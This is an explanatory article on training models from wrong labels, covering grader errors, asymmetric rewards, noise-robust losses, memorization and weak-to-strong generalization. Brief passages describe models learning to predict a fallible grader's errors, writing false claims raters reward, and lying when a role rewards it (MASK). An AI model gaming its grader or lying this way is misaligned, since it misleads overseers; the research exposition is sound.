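# Training models to contradict their labelers when the labels are wrong

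## Wrong labels, and what a model can learn from them

Most machine-learning models learn from labels. A label is the answer that a person or model, called the labeler, has attached to an example, such as "cat" for a photograph, "37" for a geometry problem, or four points out of five for a chatbot's reply. A label is wrong if it differs from the correct answer to the question asked. Labelers make mistakes, and a model that learns its labels well learns the mistakes too. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to let a model depart from wrong labels, or even to reward it for doing so.

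### How a model picks up its labeler's mistakes

The simplest use of labels is fine-tuning. Developers take a language model already trained to predict text on a very large collection of documents, give it questions with their labels, and adjust its parameters so that it assigns each label a higher probability. This adjustment does not depend on whether the label is correct, so training raises the probability of wrong labels in the same way as right ones.

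Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) suits tasks in which people find it easier to judge an answer than to write one. Raters compare pairs of replies, and a second model, the reward model, learns to score the preferred replies higher. Training then makes the language model more likely to write replies that score highly. Raters' errors can pass through the reward model to the language model. For example, raters sometimes prefer a fluent wrong answer, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists among the common faults in preference data. The reward model then learns to give fluent answers high scores, and the language model learns to write them. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, warn of models that imitate human mistakes and models that write false claims which people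 rate highly.

For mathematics and programming, developers often use an answer key or a program instead of raters to assign the reward. "Grader" here means whatever assigns the reward, whether a person, a reward model, an answer key or a program. Software graders also make mistakes. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) explains that a grader that rejects a correct answer penalizes the model for behavior it should reward, and a grader that accepts an incorrect answer rewards the model for being wrong.

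Fine-tuning copies errors more readily than reinforcement learning does. *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets* (2026), a study of speech recognition with transcripts written by another model, explains why. Fine-tuning pushes a model toward a wrong word in the transcript even if the model would never have produced it. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce the wrong word before the reward can reinforce it, so the push toward an unlikely error shrinks in proportion to the probability that the model makes it. This protection is weakest for mistakes that the model and its labeler both tend to make.

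### Random, class-dependent and systematic errors

An annotator sorting photographs of cats and dogs might hit the wrong key once in twenty pictures, whatever the picture shows. Because these errors are random, no model can predict them, and the best prediction of the next label is still the correct answer. A model that always answers correctly will match about 95% of the labels, and no model can reliably do better.

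Class-dependent errors are more common for some correct answers than for others. For example, an annotator might label one dog in five a cat but never label a cat a dog. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, found that about 10.5% of all labels were wrong, but 31% of those in the category "letter" were. AI judges' errors can be just as uneven. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reviewed 20 combinations of models, tasks and judging formats. In 14 of them, at least 70% of the judges' errors were endorsements of wrong solutions rather than rejections of right ones.

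A grader can make one kind of error more often than the other and still give correct answers a higher average reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives the arithmetic for a grader whose reward is either 1 or 0. Let ρ⁺ be the chance that it rewards an incorrect answer, and ρ⁻ the chance that it rejects a correct one. If those chances depend only on whether the answer is correct, then a correct answer earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and an incorrect one earns ρ⁺, a difference of 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. For example, if a grader passes 30% of incorrect answers and fails 10% of correct ones, correct answers earn 0.9 on average and incorrect ones earn 0.3. The difference of 0.6 is smaller than the 1 that an error-free grader would produce, but it still favors correct answers.

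Systematic errors violate the assumption behind that arithmetic because they follow a pattern in the question, so a model can learn to predict them. Suppose the annotator labels every Pomeranian a cat. A model that learns to do the same matches every label, while a model that answers correctly loses a point on each Pomeranian. *Where the Verifier Fails* describes a checking program that accepted off-by-one answers whenever the number was 10,000 or larger, and never when it was smaller, because its error tolerance was proportional to the number. People have made systematic errors too. In a 2017 robotics experiment, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought a simulated hand was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball, and they gave the behavior positive feedback.

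Such patterns turn up often in real labels. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) examined seven benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and traced many of the wrong labels to mechanical rules. Some labels came from older automatic judges that favored long answers. One such label marks as better a reply on Japanese business etiquette that wrongly says women should take the lead in meetings. Other errors were copied unchanged from an older dataset into newer ones built on it. Methods for handling noisy labels are less suited to such errors than to lopsided ones. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), they mostly assume that the chance of an error depends on the class, and learning from errors that vary with the individual example remains an open problem.

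### How common wrong labels are

On a hard labeling job, more than half the labels can be wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, randomly sampled 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions in English with the database queries meant to answer them. One researcher proposed a correction, a second checked it, and the two repeated this until the correction passed. They corrected 372 of the 600 examples, or 62%.

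*Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics problems, also reports wrong answer keys in the training data. The developers accepted a question only if a strong language model could reproduce its key. About 80% of the questions passed on the first attempt, and a further 8% passed on at least one of four more. The remaining 12% includes both questions with wrong keys and questions that were too hard for the checking model, so it can't be read as an error rate. The check also misses a wrong key whenever the checking model makes the same mistake.

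Auditors have published more about test questions than about training data. Errors in a test's answer key don't teach a model anything directly, but they do show how often careful labelers fail. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. An early second review by Epoch AI found errors in about 5% of the problems. The June 2026 revision, recorded in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. A 5% error rate may sometimes mean only that the review wasn't thorough enough.

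Programming benchmarks are little better. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken. Some tests rejected working solutions, and others passed incomplete ones. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, from February 2026, found faulty tests in at least 59.4% of the problems it audited, but it audited only problems that models often failed, which are more likely to have bad labels. FutureHouse's *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* found that published evidence directly contradicted 29% of the chemistry and biology answers in part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions.

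Easier tasks produce fewer labeling errors, but still a substantial number. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) checked samples from four datasets in which the labeler decides whether a short text agrees with a source passage, and found that 6 to 21% of the labels were wrong. In one example, the passage describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, but the text "She is the nominee in 2016" is labeled inconsistent with it. Experts re-examined only the cases where a panel of language models disagreed with the label, so these figures leave out any mistakes that the models and the labelers shared.

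The auditor, meaning whoever decides which labels are wrong, can also make mistakes. People have twice relabeled the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports that 11.1% of the original labels are wrong according to one relabeling and 15.7% according to the other. The two relabelings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of the images.

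Some of the errors that audits count are not, strictly speaking, wrong labels. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* separates incorrect answer keys from ambiguous questions and from grading faults, such as a program that expects "4" and rejects "$4.00". An audit of medical questions in *From Small to Large* (2026) upheld 60 complaints among 445 questions on which leading models disagreed. Only 4 of the 60 concerned a wrong key and 2 an outdated one. The other 54 concerned ambiguous or flawed questions, or a second, equally defensible answer.

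Preference data are even less clear-cut. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* gives estimated error rates of 3.6%, 39% and 48% for three public datasets of human preferences. Choosing between two replies at random would give 50%, and at error rates close to that, "wrong" probably has no settled meaning. Raters are also not always consistent with themselves. In one large dataset, the median rater gave clearly conflicting scores on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they had rated, according to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026).

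### Who is right when a model and a label disagree

Models can often spot wrong labels, which makes those labels less of a problem. Nahum and colleagues found that when their panel put more than 95% confidence in a different answer, the label was a human error over two thirds of the time. Land and Bikel used a subtler signal. They estimated the general ability of 114 models and then checked, for each test item, whether stronger models were more or less likely to match the label. On a hard question, agreement with the label rises with ability if the label is correct and falls if it is wrong. A strong language model, after weighing the opinions of several others, judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had wrong labels. Guo got a lower figure with a cruder signal. Of the ImageNet photographs whose labels all 66 classifiers in a set contradicted, 61% were mislabeled.

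Agreement among models can also mislead. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged cybersecurity questions on which at least half of the models chose the same answer and the answer key gave a different one. A language model with access to authoritative sources then checked 998 of these questions. It found the key wrong in 238 cases and right in 653. In the other 107 it was uncertain or rejected both answers. The threshold for disagreement was lower than in the other studies, which probably explains part of the difference in results. Models that learned from similar text may also share misconceptions. A contradiction can therefore be anything from almost surely justified to probably mistaken, and a model has to distinguish these cases to contradict its labels well.

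### Truthful answering and grader prediction

Truthfulness, honesty and accuracy have distinct meanings here. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) calls a system truthful if what it states is true, and honest if it believes what it states. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) calls a model accurate if its beliefs are true. For example, a model that believes whales are fish is inaccurate. If it says that whales are fish, it is honest but untruthful. If it says they are mammals because a biology teacher is marking the answer, it is truthful but dishonest.

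Ren and colleagues use "belief" to mean only the answer that a model gives consistently under neutral questioning. They then ask the same question in a situation that rewards a false answer, such as one where the model plays a company's press officer, and count the response as a lie if it contradicts that belief. Among the models they tested, those trained with more computation were more accurate but not more honest.

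It is hard to measure whether a model is lying. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) changed about a quarter of their own lie labels on a second check, and they point out that a model may take different things to be true while it plays a role. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" when researchers have no insight into what a model assesses as true.

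These definitions give two ways of answering under a fallible grader. Truthful answering means giving the answer the model's best estimate of the world supports. Despite the name, it is closer to what Evans and colleagues call honesty than to what they call truthfulness, because a model with poor estimates will say false things it believes. Grader prediction means giving the answer the model expects the grader to reward.

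Suppose a grader marks 100 questions and gets ten wrong, and a model knows both the subject and the grader's habits. On the other 90 questions, the correct answer is also the one the grader will reward, so answering truthfully and predicting the grader produce the same answers, and testing on those questions cannot distinguish them. If the ten errors are random, the two strategies also match on those ten, because the model cannot foresee the errors and its best guess about the grader is still the truth. They differ only when the errors are systematic. An ordinary reward then favors predicting the grader, although whether training therefore produces a model that does so is a separate question.

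Land and Bikel found that a reward model near the top of a public leaderboard agreed with 78% of the labels they had identified as wrong, while comparable models agreed with 38%. Its training data may have included those labels, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. Its responses alone cannot show which explanation is right, but in either case part of its high score came from matching wrong labels.

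### Paying a model to contradict

One remedy is an asymmetric reward, which gives more for correctly contradicting a wrong label than for correctly agreeing with a right one, or penalizes one kind of mistake more than the other. Its effect is easy to derive for a question with two possible answers. Let *w* be the model's estimate of the probability that the label is wrong. The reward is 1 for correct agreement, 1 + *b* for correct contradiction, and 0 for a mistake.

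Agreeing with the label then earns 1 − *w* on average, and contradicting it earns (1 + *b*)*w*. Contradiction pays better when

(1 + *b*)*w* > 1 − *w*, which is the same as *w* > 1/(2 + *b*).

With *b* = 0, the threshold is 0.5, so the model should contradict exactly those labels that are more likely wrong than right. With *b* = 2, the threshold drops to 0.25. Suppose the model estimates that a label is 70% likely to be right, so *w* = 0.3. Agreeing earns an average reward of 0.7, and contradicting earns 0.9. The model therefore does best to contradict such labels, even though it will be wrong 70% of the time if its estimate is accurate.

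In the cybersecurity audit, the key was wrong on 238 of the 891 questions that remained after excluding 107 unsettled ones, or 27%. Suppose a model's only information about these questions is that most other models reject the key. With *b* = 0, it earns the most reward by always agreeing with the key, which makes it right on 653 questions. With *b* = 2, it earns more by always contradicting the key, because 238 correct contradictions at 3 points each earn 714 points, against 653 for agreement. Its reward rises, but its accuracy falls from 73% to 27%. Rejecting correct labels in this way is called over-correction.

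A penalty of *d* points for a mistaken contradiction raises the threshold to (1 + *d*)/(2 + *b* + *d*), which returns to 0.5 when *d* equals *b*. The model should be more cautious on questions with many possible answers, because its own alternative can be wrong even when the label is wrong. On these questions, it should contradict the label only if (1 + *b*) times the probability that its alternative is right exceeds the probability that the label is right.

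*TRUER* (2026) describes a weighting of this general kind, used to train a scoring model that corrects rewards that are based on majority vote. The training gives extra weight to wrong answers that the majority shares and to right answers that only a minority gives. The scoring model receives neither the correct answer nor a label for which case applies, so it has to estimate both from the question and the proposed solution. The extra weight should make the model more likely to go against the majority, much as a larger *b* does.

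None of these rewards gives the model information about which labels are wrong. The bonus *b* doesn't change *w*, only the value of *w* at which the model contradicts a label. If a model is bad at ranking its labels from most to least suspect, a large bonus will make it contradict more of them without improving the ranking. The bonus also requires an auditor who can identify wrong labels for at least some questions, and the model's reward then depends on the auditor's verdict, which may be mistaken.

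These methods all raise the question of whether rewarding a model for contradicting labels that are wrong teaches it to answer truthfully or to get better at predicting when its graders err.

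## Correcting the training loss when the error rate is known

In the classical version of the problem, a model chooses between two answers, such as "dog" and "cat", and its labeler gets each answer wrong at a rate the developers know. The developers can use that rate to change the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimize, without adding a bonus for contradicting the labeler. The simplest penalty is the 0-1 loss, which is 0 if the model's answer matches the label and 1 if it doesn't.

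### An unbiased loss

In 2013, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to build a loss whose average over faulty labels equals the ordinary loss on correct ones. Suppose the labeler calls 20% of dogs cats and 20% of cats dogs. Let *a* be the cost of agreeing with a label and *c* the cost of contradicting it. A model that gives the true answer agrees with the label 80% of the time, and its average cost should be 0. A model that gives the false answer agrees 20% of the time, and its average cost should be 1:

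0.8*a* + 0.2*c* = 0

0.2*a* + 0.8*c* = 1

The solution is *a* = −1/3 and *c* = 4/3. Contradicting the label still gives a higher loss than agreeing with it on any single photograph. Over many photographs, however, the average loss is 0 for the true answer and 1 for the false one, as it would be with perfect labels.

For other error rates, let *e*(dog) be the chance that a dog gets the label "cat", and *e*(cat) the chance that a cat gets the label "dog". The corrected loss for a photograph labeled "dog" is

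[(1 − *e*(cat)) × (loss if the answer is "dog") − *e*(dog) × (loss if the answer is "cat")] / (1 − *e*(dog) − *e*(cat)),

and the formula for the label "cat" swaps the two animals.

The correction accomplishes nothing in the 20% example because both error rates are equal. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) notes that in this case the corrected 0-1 loss is only a rescaled and shifted copy of the ordinary loss. Here it is 5/3 times the ordinary loss, minus 1/3, so the same model minimizes both. Random errors at equal rates do little damage if there are enough examples. Natarajan and colleagues trained a standard classifier on a set of two-dimensional points and got 90.8% accuracy with clean labels, and 88.5% with 40% of the labels flipped and no correction.

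The correction matters when the error rates differ between classes. Suppose the labeler calls 60% of dogs cats but never calls a cat a dog. An uncorrected model does best to answer "cat" every time, because even a clear photograph of a dog will probably be labeled "cat". The corrected loss is −1.5 for matching a "dog" label and 2.5 for contradicting one. For a "cat" label, the corresponding losses are 0 and 1. On a photograph of a dog, the average loss is therefore 0.4 × (−1.5) + 0.6 × 1 = 0 for answering "dog" and 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.6 × 0 = 1 for answering "cat", so the model learns to contradict most of the labels on dogs. The corrected loss works like an asymmetric reward, except that the error rates determine the size of the asymmetry.

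Natarajan and colleagues also proved that a simple reweighting leads to the same best classifier. In this example, the reweighting counts a mismatch with a "dog" label four times as heavily as a mismatch with a "cat" label.

Both methods assume that the two error rates add up to less than 1, and that the chance of an error depends on nothing about the photograph except the true answer. They also need more data as the labels get worse. If the labeler flips 45% of labels in each direction, the corrected loss is −4.5 when the model agrees with a label and 5.5 when it contradicts one, so a few unlucky labels can dominate the average. When Natarajan and colleagues deliberately used the wrong error rates on six small datasets, accuracy mostly stayed close to what it was with the true rates.

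### Transition matrices and forward correction

With more than two classes, the errors fill a table called a transition matrix, usually written *T*. Each row is a true class, and each entry is the chance that the labeler gives that class a particular label. For the labeler who calls 60% of dogs cats, the matrix is:

| True class | Labeled "dog" | Labeled "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Cat | 0 | 1 |

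This is a noisy-channel model, in which the true class is the input and a sometimes incorrect label is the output. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) used the matrix in two ways. Its backward correction multiplies the losses by the inverse of *T*, which extends the unbiased loss to many classes. Its forward correction changes the prediction instead of the loss. The network estimates the true class, the matrix converts that estimate into a prediction of the label, and training compares the predicted label with the observed one.

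Suppose the network gives a photograph a 90% chance of showing a dog. The chance of a "dog" label is then 0.9 × 0.4 = 36%, and the chance of a "cat" label is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 64%. Because a "cat" label is likely, training on one changes the network's estimate only slightly. Over many photographs of dogs, 40% of the labels are "dog" and 60% are "cat", and the network fits them best by giving each photograph a 100% chance of showing a dog. After training, the developers discard the matrix and keep the network's own estimate.

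Forward correction therefore has the network estimate the true answer and the matrix convert that estimate into a prediction of the grader's label. But the training loss measures only the final prediction, so if the matrix is wrong, the network will learn a compensating error in its estimate of the truth.

Patrini and colleagues' experiments show how much depends on the matrix. They gave images in each affected class a particular wrong label 60% of the time, then compared ordinary training with forward correction. The images came from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

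| Test accuracy (%) | Uncorrected | Known matrix | Estimated matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 53.0 | 97.3 | 64.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.6 | 84.5 | 74.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 17.1 | 68.4 | 15.9 |

To estimate the matrix, they first trained an uncorrected network on the faulty labels. For each class, they found the image the network was most confident would have that class's label, assumed the image belonged to the class, and read off the probabilities the network gave to all the other labels. This works if every class has some unmistakable examples and if images of that class are more likely to get its label than images of any other class.

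On CIFAR-100, the second condition failed at the 60% error rate because the errors changed each class's label to the next one in its group, so most beavers were labeled "dolphin" and most dolphins "otter". The image most likely to be labeled "dolphin" was therefore a beaver. An estimator that treats that image as a typical dolphin gets the matrix wrong however much data it has, which probably explains much of the drop from 68.4% accuracy with the known matrix to 15.9% with the estimated one. At a 20% error rate, the estimated matrix gave 64.2%, close to the 68.1% with the known one.

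### Mixing the label with the model's own guess

Developers who don't know the error rates can combine the labels with the model's own predictions. In *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014) replaced each label with a weighted mixture of the two. The "soft" version gives the label a weight of 0.95 and the model's probabilities a weight of 0.05. The "hard" version gives the label a weight of 0.8 and the model's most probable answer a weight of 0.2. These weights worked best on MNIST. Reed and colleagues described the method as giving the learner a justification to "disagree" with a label, and warned that too much skepticism could produce a "delusional agent".

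The dogs labeled "cat" 60% of the time illustrate that warning. Under hard bootstrapping, if the model currently answers "dog", the average weight on "dog" in its training targets is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.52, just enough to keep it answering "dog". If it currently answers "cat", the average weight on "dog" is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and it will go on answering "cat". The result therefore depends on the model's initial answer. Bootstrapping can help a model that already knows a good deal about dogs, but it will entrench the labeler's mistakes in a model that has learned everything from this labeler.

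The gains were uneven. Hard bootstrapping raised accuracy at recognizing emotions in faces from 85.3% to 86.8%. For finding people in photographs, where annotators had often failed to mark everyone present, it raised average precision from 30.9% to 44.6%. Average precision reflects both false alarms and misses. When OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a much weaker model's labels, it used an auxiliary confidence loss that also mixes the labels with GPT-4's own guesses.

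Reed and colleagues also tried having the network learn the transition matrix together with its other weights. They noted that ordinary training doesn't make the network's intermediate guess correspond to the true class, because the loss depends only on the final prediction of the label. To give the guess a meaning, they added a second task, reconstructing the image from it, which constrains the guess using the images rather than the labels.

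### Losses that need no error rates

*Peer Loss Functions* (Liu and Guo, 2019) removes the need to know the error rates in a different way. It borrows from peer prediction, a family of schemes for paying people to report honestly when nobody can check their answers. For each example, peer loss takes the ordinary loss and subtracts the loss from scoring the model's answer to one randomly chosen example against the label of another. A model that agrees with labels only because it favors a common answer will agree with these mismatched labels just as often, so it gains nothing.

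Suppose there are 50 dogs and 50 cats, and the labeler again calls 60% of the dogs cats. The labels are then 20 "dog" and 80 "cat". A model that always answers "cat" mismatches 20% of the labels, while a model that always answers correctly mismatches 30%, so the first model has the lower ordinary loss. The model that always answers "cat" also mismatches 20% of randomly paired labels, so its peer loss is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. The correct model mismatches 50% of randomly paired labels, so its peer loss is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The correct model therefore has the lower peer loss, and calculating it doesn't require knowing the 60% error rate.

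Liu and Guo proved that, on average, label errors only shrink the peer loss, multiplying it by one minus the sum of the two error rates. In the example, perfect labels would have given the correct model a peer loss of −0.5, and 0.4 times that is −0.2. The proof requires the same two conditions as the unbiased loss: the error rates must add up to less than 1, and errors must depend only on the true class. Minimizing peer loss is guaranteed to give the most accurate classifier only if the two classes are equally common. Otherwise, it minimizes the sum of the classifier's error rates on the two classes, which can reduce accuracy on the common class. Weighting the subtracted term fixes this, but calculating the right weight requires some knowledge of the label error rates, so in practice developers have to tune it.

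Peer loss reached 90.1% accuracy on a set of DNA sequences with balanced classes and label error rates of 20% and 40%. Ordinary training reached 71.4%, and the unbiased loss, which was given the true error rates, reached 83.2%. The advantage of peer loss was much smaller on CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels wrong, where it reached 83.8% against 82.1%.

*Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) proposes losses that also don't require known error rates. A loss is asymmetric in this sense if a model trained on a mixture of labels minimizes it by putting all its confidence in the most common one. The term doesn't refer to asymmetric rewards for agreement and contradiction. Suppose dogs of some kind are labeled "dog" 60% of the time and "cat" 40%. A model minimizes cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, by giving "dog" a probability of 60%, but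 it minimizes an asymmetric loss by giving "dog" a probability of 100%. Many asymmetric losses also cap the penalty for contradicting any one label, which weakens the pressure to memorize errors.

The guarantee is that the model with the lowest loss on the faulty labels also has the lowest loss on correct ones. It rests on these assumptions:

- For every single input, the correct label is more probable than any particular wrong label.
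- Each input has one true class, and the network is flexible enough to fit the true classes perfectly.
- The loss is asymmetric for the mixture of labels that actually occurs.

The first assumption can hold even when most labels are wrong. With ten classes and errors spread evenly, it still holds when 80% of labels are wrong, because the correct label appears 20% of the time and each wrong label only about 9%. Under those conditions on MNIST, a model trained with one asymmetric loss reached 96.7% accuracy, compared with 22.7% for cross-entropy. But the assumption has to hold for each input, not just on average.

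Even when it does hold, the guarantee applies to the best possible model, which training may not find. Zhou and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels in some classes changed to one particular wrong class, so the correct label was still the most common in those classes, at 60%. Their three asymmetric losses nevertheless scored between 56% and 61%, well below the 74.7% of plain cross-entropy. They attributed this to underfitting, meaning the networks had not learned enough from the labels. When they combined two of the losses with another, they got 79% to 80%.

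### Early learning and memorization

A large network can memorize every label it is given, including the wrong ones, but *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) found that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorize individual ones. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, showed this effect on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabeled photographs, but later it predicted the wrong labels it was given.

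They proved that this also happens in a much simpler linear model, and the proof shows why. At first, every example pushes the model about equally hard. Most labels are correct, so the combined push is toward the truth. As the model fits the correctly labeled examples, their push fades, while the mislabeled examples push harder because the model contradicts them more confidently. Eventually the mislabeled examples dominate, and the model memorizes them.

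Liu and colleagues kept a record of the model's earlier predictions for each example and added a term to the loss that favors agreement with them. The term nearly cancels the gradient from wrong labels and maintains the gradient from correct ones, so training can continue rather than stopping early.

Recent work has found the same sequence in language models. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained models on addition problems, some with wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. The models first learned to give the correct sums even for those problems (5485 in this example), and only later memorized the wrong answers. By the end of training, they reproduced the wrong answers almost perfectly and still added correctly on new problems. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) uses a similar effect in reinforcement learning. It replaces a problem's label with the model's most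 common answer if that answer keeps gaining probability early in training and stays consistent.

How much wrong labels harm a model depends on both the kind of training and the kind of error. According to a review in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), when 20 to 60% of labels are wrong, fine-tuning only a small set of parameters is generally more robust than fine-tuning all of them, apparently because it leaves less room for memorizing. *Shape of Thought* (2025) cites earlier findings that many isolated miscalculations in training examples do little harm to language models, but even a few logical errors that corrupt every later step do harm them.

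Models don't always learn correct labels before wrong ones, though. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained small networks on addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock. The networks fitted wrong labels slightly faster than correct ones from the start, and a test on MNIST showed the same order, so stopping early would not have helped in either case. Both experiments used every example in every training step, and Liu and Lu suggest that wrong labels can then influence training more per example.

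With 80% of the labels wrong, the network answered poorly but had still learned the rule. Liu and Lu recovered almost perfect accuracy by keeping only the strongest wave-like component of each neuron's weights. They knew what to keep because mathematicians had already worked out how a similar network solves this task. The errors were also of the least harmful kind, because they were spread evenly over 112 wrong answers. Each wrong answer had a probability of about 0.7%, against 20% for the right one.

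### Where labels alone cannot reveal the truth

None of this helps if the labeler is usually wrong about a recognizable kind of question and the developers don't know it. Suppose a labeler sees many photographs of Pomeranians and labels 80% of them "cat". For someone who has never heard of the breed, two explanations fit:

| | If Pomeranians are dogs | If Pomeranians are cats |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler's error rate on Pomeranians | 80% | 20% |
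| Expected labels on 100 photographs | 80 "cat", 20 "dog" | 80 "cat", 20 "dog" |

The labels are the same in both cases, so any method that uses only the photographs and their labels will give the same answer in both and be wrong in one. Collecting more labels wouldn't help. Zhou and colleagues use this argument to defend their first assumption. Without prior knowledge, they argue, a method that succeeded where wrong labels predominate would have to fail where correct labels predominate.

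Knowing the labeler's overall error rate doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose there are 500 cats and 500 dogs, 100 of the dogs are Pomeranians, and the labeler calls 80 of the Pomeranians cats but makes no other mistakes. The error rate for dogs as a whole is then 80 in 500, or 16%. If the unbiased loss uses that rate, the average loss on a Pomeranian is 0.76 for answering "dog" and 0.24 for answering "cat". Peer loss is also lower for the wrong model, at −0.46 for one that calls Pomeranians cats and −0.42 for one that is always right. Both methods assume that the labeler is equally likely to mislabel any dog, but this labeler mislabels only Pomeranians.

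A separate transition matrix for each kind of input would fix this, and *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) writes loss correction in that form. With an error rate of 80% for Pomeranians, the unbiased loss again assigns 0 to "dog" and 1 to "cat". But the 80% can't be estimated from the labels, because they are equally compatible with an error rate of 20%.

An auditor can supply reliable labels. If all Pomeranians belong to the same species, a single reliable label is enough to identify it. With an auditor who errs at random 10% of the time, the majority of three labels is right 97% of the time. In real datasets, a few clean labels can improve accuracy more than an elaborate correction does. Patrini and colleagues had a million clothing photographs with faulty labels and 50,000 with checked ones. Ordinary training on the million gave 68.9% accuracy, and forward correction, with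 a matrix estimated from the checked labels, raised that to 69.8%. Training on the 50,000 alone gave 75.2%. Training the corrected model further on the 50,000 gave 80.4%.

A second labeler with different habits can reveal that some labels are wrong. If one labeler calls most Pomeranians cats and the other calls most of them dogs, at least one labeler is usually mistaken, though the disagreement doesn't show which.

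Prior knowledge can also break the tie, and a language model has plenty of it before it receives any labels. A strong model's guesses can even serve as the starting point for estimating the labeler's transition matrix. Suppose a labeler marks Pomeranians as "not dogs" 80% of the time. The model assigns a 95% prior probability to Pomeranians being dogs, but treats a labeler who is wrong about a breed 80% of the time as ten times less likely than one who is wrong 20% of the time. The odds that Pomeranians are dogs are then 95 × 1 to 5 × 10, a probability of about 66%. The model should contradict the labeler, but with much less confidence than it started with, and more labels of the same kind will not change that probability.

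## GPT-4 trained on labels from a much weaker model

In the Pomeranian example, prior knowledge lets a model contradict a labeler who is usually wrong about the breed. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI began the study of this effect in large language models with *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023). They fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, and GPT-4 became more accurate than those labels.

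Later work still uses the experiment's design and its measure of success, although GPT-2 dates from 2019 and much stronger models have long since replaced GPT-4.

In the experiment, the small model stood in for people and the large one for a future model whose work people can't check. In a later post, *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, one of the team wrote that they might want a model to tell the truth on hard questions nobody can answer. They would train it on questions that people can answer, though less accurately than the model could.

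### The design and the performance gap recovered

For each task, Burns and colleagues split the training data in half. They fine-tuned a small model, the weak labeler, on the first half with correct labels and had it label the second half. They then fine-tuned a large model, the student, on those weak labels. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels and called its accuracy the ceiling. All the models came from the GPT-4 family and had been trained only to predict text before this fine-tuning. That earlier training took about ten million times as much computing power for the largest model as for the smallest.

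They used three kinds of task:

- 22 language datasets, converted to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct. Guessing gives 50% accuracy.
- Chess puzzles, in which the model has to find the best next move.
- Reward modeling, in which the model predicts which of two chatbot replies a human rater preferred. The "correct" labels here are the raters' own choices, so even the ceiling model learned from fallible labels.

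The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the student with both the labeler and the ceiling:

PGR = (student's accuracy − labeler's accuracy) / (ceiling − labeler's accuracy)

Suppose the labeler is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90%, and the student reaches 75%. The student gained 15 of a possible 30 percentage points, so its PGR is 50%. A student that copied the labeler exactly would have a PGR of 0, and one that did worse than the labeler would have a negative PGR. The measure becomes unstable when the gap between labeler and ceiling is small. If the labeler scored 88% and the ceiling were 90%, a change of one percentage point in the student's accuracy would move the PGR by 50 points.

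### Results of ordinary fine-tuning

Students trained on weak labels in the ordinary way beat their labelers in almost every setting, but by very different margins.

| Task | Typical PGR | With a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Over 20% even with very weak labelers, often over 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest labelers, sometimes over 40% when labeler and student are close in size | Falls |
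| Reward modeling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Improves little |

PGR can be positive even when the labels didn't help. On chess, some students with very weak labelers did worse than the same model with no fine-tuning. PGR doesn't show this because it compares the student with its labeler, not with the model before fine-tuning.

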